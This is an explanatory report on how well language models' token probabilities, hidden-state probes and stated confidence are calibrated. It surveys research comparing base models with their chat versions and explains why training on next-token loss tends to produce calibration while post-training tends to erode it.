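# What a language model's probabilities and hidden states know that its assistant does not say

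## The predictor, the assistant persona and four ways to read what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Most people encounter one as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in the voice of a helpful character. Researchers can also read the network's probabilities and the internal numbers it computes them from. These sometimes contain more accurate information than the assistant's answers, or measure uncertainty better than the assistant's stated confidence does. This affects how far users should trust an assistant, and whether tests that only question the assistant underrate the network.

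### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, formally describe a model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 after some question, and "York" a probability of 0.9 after "New", then "New York" has a probability of 0.54.

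In training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Its penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard result that only the true conditional distribution minimises this penalty in expectation. If "Paris" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, a predictor gets the lowest expected penalty by giving it a probability of 0.7.

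The network learns a distribution over text, and it learns facts only from text that states them. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. With no other source of information, it may well name France as the reigning champion.

### From predictor to assistant

A network that has had only this training is a base model, which continues any document it is given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how developers at Anthropic and elsewhere turn a base model into an assistant. The developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's part. One early method needed no further training. It placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Developers now also train the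 network on such dialogues, adjusting its parameters to make accurate and helpful replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less probable. This stage is called post-training, and it produces a chat model.

"The model" can refer to two things. The predictor is the trained network, considered as a system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The assistant persona is the character whose replies the chat model has learned to produce. Marks and colleagues compare them to an author and a character in the author's story. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model, the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the dialogue layout. The network continued the line as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and metadata instead of a poem. Here the predictor produced text without the assistant persona. Researchers disagree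 about how much of a chat model's behaviour the persona accounts for, but the distinction holds either way.

If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better or may have the fact wrong too. Marks and colleagues use this distinction to sort assistants' errors. They suspect that when an assistant miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", the network itself lacks the correct number. Such an error shows no gap between predictor and persona, because a gap exists only when the network contains the right information and the assistant's answer leaves it out.

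The comparison with an author can mislead in two ways. First, post-training changes the network's parameters, so the predictor inside a chat model is no longer the base model it came from. The predictor is also not a second speaker with its own opinions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is any "true authentic voice of the base LLM" for a clever prompt to uncover. Saying that a predictor "knows" something means only that some score computed from the network separates right answers from wrong ones.

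### Four readings of one question

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Sydney". (The example and its figures are invented; the capital is Canberra.) This reply is the answer given, and it is the only thing many benchmarks record. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that it is unreliable evidence of what a model knows. The reply may change with the wording of the question or with the rule for picking tokens. A rule that picks the most probable token at each step can even produce a wrong answer when a correct one has a higher overall probability.

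The researcher now asks how sure the model is, and it writes "90%", which is its stated confidence. Some researchers ask for a phrase instead of a percentage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to numbers between 0 and 1. The network produces either form token by token, as it produced "Sydney", and nothing forces the stated confidence to match the probability that the network gave to the answer.

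The network outputs token probabilities directly. Here the model might have given "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, a near tie that the reply did not show. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction, since researchers have to elicit or interpret the others. But long answers tend to have low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together, so researchers often correct for length. Different names for the same place, such as "NYC" and "New York City", also split the probability between them. One way around this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of the word "True", which the literature writes as P(True).

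Before it produces probabilities, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every layer and every position in the text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using these numbers. It might score "Canberra" above "Sydney" even though the token probabilities favour "Sydney".

Any two of these readings can disagree, so there are six possible gaps within a single network, and more if a base model is included in the comparison. In the Australian example, the stated confidence is 40 percentage points higher than the token probability, and the probe and the token probabilities rank the two cities in opposite orders. The answer given and the token probabilities agree on which city comes first. The claim that "the model knows more than the assistant tells us" can therefore be true for one pair of readings and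 false for another, so anyone making it needs to specify the pair and the network or networks the readings came from.

Gekhman and colleagues build the same requirement into their definition of knowledge. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and define the model's degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher. A model then has one degree of knowledge when its token probabilities are used for scoring and another when a probe is used, and the definition doesn't treat either as the real one.

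The readings also require different levels of access. Anyone with a chat window can collect answers and stated confidence. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them or the model's parameters are public, and a probe requires access to the hidden states. Outside researchers therefore do most of this work on open-weight models, which are often smaller than the leading commercial ones.

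### Calibration, its error measures, and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated when it agrees with the frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, the probability of a correct prediction, given confidence p, equals p for every p from 0 to 1. No finite set of answers can establish that exactly, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the bins:

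ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence and get 70 right, then give another 100 at 60% confidence and get 60 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20 in the 90% bin and matches it in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 80 of the 100 answers given at 60% confidence had been right, the model would have been underconfident by 0.20 in that group and overconfident by 0.20 in the other, for an ECE of 0.20. With all 200 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, for an ECE of 0.

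A low ECE is also weak evidence that a model knows the answers. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy on every question.

The missing property is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Medicine uses the same measure for surgical risk scores, and *Perioperative risk scores* gives 0.5 as the value for random guessing. The model that always states 50% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the model with the two groups of 100 reaches only about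 0.55. If the second model lowered its 90% statements to 70%, its ECE would fall from 0.10 to zero, but its AUROC would not change because the answers would stay in the same order.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The two-group model scores 0.245. Correcting its 90% statements to 70% lowers the score to 0.225, and all of the improvement comes from calibration, since the order of the answers stays the same. A model that stated the overall accuracy of 65% on every question would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.2275. The corrected model does better by 0.0025 because it separates the more accurate group of answers from the less accurate one.

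The choice of reading can change these figures a great deal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen3 (30B), an open-weight model, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. Its ECE was 0.14 by the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.19 by P(True), 0.57 by the scale of phrases and 0.68 by stated percentages. Part of the spread probably comes from the procedure, because the probabilities of the four letters cannot add up to more than 1, whereas the other readings asked about each option separately, so the model could write "90%" beside all four. Even so, calling this model well or badly calibrated is useless without specifying the reading.

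Developers seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### What "knows more" can mean

The least that a gap between the predictor and the assistant persona might reveal is the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty. The predictor's token probabilities may be split about evenly between two cities that could be the capital, while the assistant persona states an answer with 90% confidence. A user who read the probabilities would then know to look the answer up, but wouldn't learn the answer from them.

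Knowledge of facts is a stronger finding, because it requires a reading that ranks the correct answer first where the assistant gave a wrong one, as the probe did with Canberra. Good calibration is not evidence of this, since a model can be well calibrated without any knowledge of which answer is right.

Showing that a model's ability exceeds the human level requires comparing the model with people as well as comparing the readings with each other. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that human ability is not an upper limit for predictors. It gives the example of lists on the internet that show the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer of such a list only had to multiply the primes, but a predictor has to factor the product to predict them.

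Language models passed people at predicting the next token years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess each next token in web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat all of them. The models' lead shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Yet models that small were poor at answering questions. Much of the skill lies in predicting small regularities of text, so a superhuman score is not evidence that a model has superhuman answers that its assistant persona doesn't give.

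Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made a more telling comparison in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 abstracts of published neuroscience studies and wrote a second version of each with the result changed. Human experts picked the real version 63.4% of the time. The researchers counted the version with the higher probability per token as a model's choice, and these choices were right 81.4% of the time. Tests found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods. Accuracy rose with the difference between the two versions' scores, which Luo and colleagues call calibration but this report calls discrimination.

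That study scored models by token probability and compared them with people, so it measures how well the predictor makes a two-way choice, but not what an assistant would have answered. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation hinders scientific inference, since base models did slightly better than their chat versions, but they scored both by probability. To show that the assistant persona leaves this ability unused, someone would have to ask the chat models to choose between the same pairs of abstracts and find that their answers are less accurate than the choices their probabilities imply.

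## Reading a base model's probabilities and why they tend to be calibrated

Luo and colleagues supplied both versions of each abstract, so they could read a model's preference directly from its probabilities. An open-ended question has no list of candidate answers, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Researchers use several procedures to turn token probabilities into confidence in an answer, and the same model can look well calibrated under one and badly calibrated under another.

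### From token probabilities to confidence in an answer

The simplest procedure is to make the question multiple choice. The prompt lists the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probability of each letter as the next token. One run of the network gives a confidence for every option. Some probability usually falls on other tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the term "unexpressed mass" for probability outside the declared answers. If three letters receive 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the unexpressed mass is 0.10, and dividing each figure by 0.90 makes the three add up to 1. This method suits benchmarks with fixed options, but listing the options makes the task easier because the model only has to compare a few candidates.

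When a question has no answer options, the researcher can multiply the token probabilities of a complete answer to get its probability. This works when an answer has one natural wording, as a number does, but most answers have several. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, which a model might name by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives these strings probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and gives "Rome" 0.30. A researcher who compared only "Paris" with "Rome" would count the model as wrong, although the three Paris answers total 0.70.

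In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem for how wordings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for a fixed amount of probability. Their correction adjusts each option's probability for how likely that option was in this kind of task to begin with, so a wording no longer loses just because it is rare everywhere. The corrected score can rank answers, but it is no longer a probability, so it can't serve directly as a confidence.

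Competition between wordings doesn't always change which option wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost to other wordings by subtracting each option's probability from the total for all its synonyms and adding up the differences. If the probability on strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, it can't change which one wins. In the example, the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" is 0.05, while the other two wordings of Paris hold 0.45, enough to reverse the order.

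Length also distorts a sentence's probability. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 0.35. Length normalisation replaces the product with the average per token (strictly the geometric mean), which here is 0.9. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens when they used an answer's probability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so the total would partly have measured length. The average separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat. But an average of 0.9 per token doesn't mean that a sentence has a 90% chance of being true, so normalised scores can be used to rank answers but can't be checked for calibration as they stand.

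P(True) avoids the problems of wording and length because the proposed answer is part of the question. Kadavath and colleagues offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and read the probabilities of the two letters, so the judgement rests on a single token even when the proposed answer is a whole computer program. However, a base model often needs worked examples in the prompt, called few-shot prompting, to continue such an unusual document sensibly. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot.

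The procedure that takes the most computation is to draw many answers to the same question and count how many agree. The results depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program picks a token. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, so the share of samples that name Paris estimates the total probability of all its wordings. If that total is 0.7, an estimate from 50 samples will typically be off by six or seven percentage points. Sampling at any other temperature estimates an altered distribution, which can also be useful. Lamb and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that adjusting the temperature can improve calibration for answers grouped by meaning. Sampling also works when a provider releases no token probabilities, if users can set the temperature.

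The researcher also needs a rule for deciding which answers agree. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses exact matches or word overlap for short factual answers, and a second language model as judge when the wording varies more. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge receives ten answers at a time, with instructions to ignore phrasing, length and expressions of doubt, so that "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" fall into one group. Merging different answers by mistake raises the measured confidence, and separating equivalent ones lowers it.

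Sampling suits open questions whose answers come down to a few words. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and measured how much they varied, without grouping equivalent ones. On trivia, the answers varied less when the model was right. On programming problems, low variation became a weaker sign of correctness as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

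### The first large test on base models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, BIG Bench (a large collection of tasks), and three smaller benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which targets common human misconceptions. All the results concern base models, except for a brief test of a chat model. That model was poorly calibrated, but changing the temperature largely fixed this.

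When the answer options were labeled with letters, the largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy across BIG Bench, and even on TruthfulQA and a set of logic questions that the models found hard. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's own format, which requires the model to write out the chosen option in full instead of giving its letter.

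These models only had to compare the listed options. To test whether they could judge an option by itself, the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model gave the new option too little probability, and 20 worked examples didn't help. The researchers also showed each question with a single answer, once with the correct one and once with a random wrong one, and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated on this task, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. So the models probably did badly with "none of the above" more because of how they handled that phrase than because they couldn't judge single answers.

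The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing word. With one fixed prompt for all tasks, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the values were badly calibrated. For example, almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. When the prompt contained 20 examples from the same task, calibration became reasonable, while AUROC improved much less. It seems that the network already had the information to rank its answers, and that the examples mostly helped it turn that ranking into calibrated probabilities.

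Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the models' answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Performance on the short-answer tasks improved further when the prompt also showed five of the model's sampled answers before asking about one of them. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge than larger models' answers, whatever the size of the model judging them. One explanation from Kadavath and colleagues is that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid. The model produced those answers because it gave them a fair amount of probability, so its errors are ones it rated as plausible.

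Calibration trends across model sizes need careful interpretation because accuracy changes with size too. The small models got almost every school mathematics and programming problem wrong, so they could look calibrated by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang et al., 2026) concludes that raw calibration scores are not a robust way to compare models unless the comparison accounts for accuracy. Part of the reason is that a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, whereas one that is right 20% of the time can be overconfident by up to 80.

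P(True) requires a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a network has information about its chances of answering correctly before it writes anything. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. They then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict its success from the question alone, a prediction they call P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. On passages with a missing word, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the P(IK) values were much too low. P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers placed the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

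A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same design, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On those that only B got right, A's was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. P(IK) therefore partly reflects the particular model, but the differences are small.

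### Why training on prediction favours calibration

Developers don't train base models to give calibrated answers to trivia questions. The pressure towards calibration comes from the logarithmic penalty used in next-token training. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on only 60% of them. If each question has two outcomes, the favoured answer and anything else, the model's expected penalty is

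−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696.

Lowering its confidence to 60% on every one of these questions would change the penalty to

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673.

A confidence of 50% gives 0.693, so the overconfident model does slightly worse than one that treats every question as a coin toss.

The model only has to respond differently when its confidence is 70% to make this correction, without identifying which answers are wrong. If it could also distinguish a half of the questions on which it is right 80% of the time from a half on which it is right 40% of the time, matching its confidence to each half would lower the penalty to 0.587. This further reduction is nearly four times as large as the first, but it requires the model to learn something about the questions themselves.

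The training incentive to correct a calibration error also weakens as the error shrinks. On questions the model gets right 60% of the time, moving its probability from 61% to 60% reduces the loss by only 0.0002, about a hundredth of the reduction from moving it from 70% to 60%. Training should therefore remove large calibration errors but leave small ones.

### From calibrated tokens to calibrated meanings

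The calculation treats the answer "Paris" as a single outcome, but the training penalty applies to exact strings of tokens and doesn't treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain how a network trained this way could still be calibrated about meanings.

The definition of calibration starts with a function, B, that assigns every possible answer string to a group. If B groups answers by meaning, all the ways of saying "Paris" form one group. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable group, and the model counts as right if the correct answer belongs to that group. The model is calibrated with respect to B if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

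Correcting an overconfident model then means multiplying the probability of every string in the leading group by the same factor below 1 and rescaling the distribution so that it adds up to 1. In the example with Paris and Rome, the factor is 0.643. After rescaling, the three wordings of Paris fall from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.17, which gives Paris 60% in total, and "Rome" rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The wordings within a group keep their proportions, so the expected reduction in loss on the full text of the answer is the same 0.023 as in the case with two outcomes, however many wordings there are.

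Nakkiran and colleagues consider every rule that chooses the factor, within fixed limits on its size, from the model's confidence in its leading group. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no such rule would lower its expected penalty, and they prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. The proof uses the fact that when a rule changes the leading group's probability very slightly, the penalty changes in proportion to the difference between confidence and accuracy. If the two differ at some level of confidence, a small change in the right direction lowers the penalty. If they agree at every level, no small change lowers it, and because the penalty is a convex function of these adjustments, no large change does either. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model is close to calibrated when it is close to optimal.

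This equivalence holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, so it can't by itself show that real models are calibrated. They will be calibrated only if training finds and uses the available corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that corrections a base model can easily learn would barely lower its loss after training, because training would already have made them. They haven't proved this for real language models, but a theorem from earlier work on neural networks partly supports it. Roughly, if a small network can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them.

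The remaining question is when a correction is easy to learn. A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it chooses one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what each token's probability would have to become:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (f − 1) × g]

Here f is the factor for the leading group, and g is the probability that an answer with this beginning will end up in that group. Suppose f is 0.643. For an answer that starts with "Paris", g is 1, so the bracket is 0.643. For one that starts with "Rome", g is 0, so the bracket is 1. If 70% of answers that start with "The" go on to name Paris, the bracket for "The" is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability and "Rome" gains a third. "The" keeps the same probability, because starting with it doesn't make either city more likely.

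To apply this formula at the first token, the network needs g before it has generated any of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if g is available to the network at each point in the answer, a small additional circuit is enough to make the correction. The proof covers only what a network can represent, and it remains a conjecture that training will produce the correction. They simplify the resulting condition to whether the network can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. This doesn't require identifying the correct answer, so it differs from P(IK), a related prediction of whether the answer will be right.

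The argument also depends on the questions resembling the model's training text. Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA as a case where they don't, so their account allows for miscalibration there. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same benchmark, which is consistent with this account because their models could see the correct answer among the options, and because the theory doesn't imply that calibration must fail outside its conditions. Kadavath and colleagues also note that their analysis cannot separate the truth from what people say, and calibration learned from text has the same limitation wherever the text is systematically wrong.

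Loss optimality could also explain why calibration was less consistent in earlier neural networks such as image classifiers, which are sometimes well calibrated and sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training practice. Developers of language models monitor the loss on unseen data and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the number of errors and often keep training while that loss gets worse.

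### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions were all open-ended and came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five examples that led the model to reply with a word or phrase, with a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with chain-of-thought, which is written reasoning followed by an answer.

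For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. For mathematics problems, they could mostly compare the final answers as strings. For factual questions, they used another language model to extract the core of each answer and judge which ones matched. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and scored that group as right or wrong. They then computed a smoothed form of ECE that avoids hard boundaries between bins.

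Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. The sentence examples encouraged the models to phrase the same answer in different ways, so the similar results for the two styles support the claim that calibration can hold at the level of meaning. Base models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues did see calibration improve with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. A small model can be calibrated on hard factual questions that it mostly gets wrong, because its answers vary and the largest group of matching answers is small.

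Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Chat models differ from base models in several ways at once, so Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one line of development. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second had also received supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example conversations. The third had received the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the answers that people or other models preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which applies to training with the usual log penalty but not to DPO.

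The Mistral comparison covers only one line of models with 7 billion parameters, so it can't establish that every kind of preference training has the same effect. In their first abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning for breaking calibration, but in their ICLR abstract they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim than that, since the supervised model had also been instruction-tuned.

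Chain-of-thought also made base models miscalibrated. On the mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when they had to answer immediately became underconfident when they could reason first. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration might fail when models reason before answering, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer from the question. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

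The model appears underconfident when the accuracy of its most common answer is compared with the share of solutions that reach that answer. Suppose that 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the correct answer and the other 20 make scattered mistakes. The most common answer is then correct with a share of only 60%. This pattern was common on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but its share was well below 100%. In the example, 60% is too low as a confidence in the most common answer, but it is accurate for a single solution picked at random from the 50. Whether the model counts as underconfident therefore depends on which of these the confidence is supposed to describe.

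Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, they trained a LoRA adapter for each of the three styles of reply. (LoRA trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original network fixed.) Given only a GSM8K question, each adapter had to produce the same distribution of final answers that the base model gave over 50 samples. For chain-of-thought replies, the adapter had to predict the final answers without generating the reasoning. The researchers then measured how far each adapter's distribution was from its target on 2,000 held-out questions.

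The models whose answer distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated. The large prediction errors occurred with chain-of-thought, and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This test of calibration doesn't require knowing the correct answers, since the adapter learns only from the model's own output, so a researcher could in principle apply it to questions nobody has answered yet. But the evidence is 15 cases from one model family and one benchmark, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The evidence supports the proposed condition but doesn't show how well the test would predict calibration among models that all answer in the same style.

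## Comparing a base model with its chat version

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models were overconfident on questions where base models were well calibrated. Post-training changes a network's parameters, but researchers usually change the prompt too, giving the base model a plain document and the chat model a conversation. Either change could affect the probabilities.

### What a fair comparison keeps the same

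A fair comparison tests a base model and the chat model made from it on the same questions, and measures confidence the same way in both. Comparing the probabilities one model assigns to answer letters with the percentages the other states would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of changing the measure, which can be the larger of the two.

The researcher should also test the chat model with and without its chat template, the fixed layout and special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Without the template, the chat model receives the same plain document as the base model, so any difference between them comes from the parameters. Adding the template shows how much the conversation format contributes.

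Chat models often open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probability of "B" as the first token can be a poor guide to the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:" and reading the letter probabilities for the next token. The comparison should also report accuracy.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 chart

The loss of calibration became widely known through two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU and recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network, the reward model, learns from people's choices between replies, and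 the chat model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

An error of 0.074 looks small, but the method of counting keeps it low, since three of the four probabilities for each question belong to wrong options. Suppose a model always gave its chosen letter a probability of 1 and was right 86.4% of the time, which was GPT-4's accuracy in OpenAI's main MMLU test. Its chosen letters would be overconfident by 13.6 percentage points. Each of the other letters would have a probability of 0 and be correct 4.5% of the time. The ECE over all four letters would be

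0.25 × 0.136 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.068.

If OpenAI computed the ECE from all the points in its chart, then 0.074 is about what complete certainty would produce at that accuracy. (GPT-4's accuracy on the subset may have been different.)

Post-training did not make GPT-4 less able. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and post-training greatly improved the model's TruthfulQA score. But OpenAI tested one model on one benchmark and didn't separate the effects of training and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the GPT-4 report as an exception that later releases did not follow.

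### Six pairs of models under three conditions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of training and format in six base and chat pairs of open-weight models, two sizes from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, they tested the base model, the chat model without its template and the chat model with it. They took the option whose letter had the highest probability as the model's answer.

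| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat model without template | ECE, chat model with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
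| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Calibration error rose in every pair, both with post-training and again with the chat template. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the two steps contributed about equally. For Gemma 3 (4B), nearly all of the increase from 0.062 to 0.421 came with post-training. On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template another 0.027. The template's share also includes the effect of a small change in wording, because the plain prompt introduced a multiple-choice question "with answer" and the chat prompt contained an instruction to answer one.

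Accuracy rose too, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and a further 1.1 with the template. The more accurate a model is, the less its confidence can exceed its accuracy, so the change in accuracy can't explain the loss of calibration.

These figures are not on the same scale as GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they calculated the Brier score from the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did, but their results fit a score based on the chosen answer alone. With its template, Gemma 3 (4B) was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy could not score above about 0.355 across all four options, but it would score almost exactly 0.419 on the chosen answer alone if it always gave that answer a probability of 1. The comparison within each pair still holds, since the method was the same for all three conditions.

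Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some sets of questions about images but improved on more of them.

### Asking the models to judge an answer

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, once for each of the four options. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage and as one of seven phrases. For the chat models with a template, they also varied whose message contained the proposed answer. The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs.

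| Condition | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat model without template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat model with template, answer in the assistant's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat model with template, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

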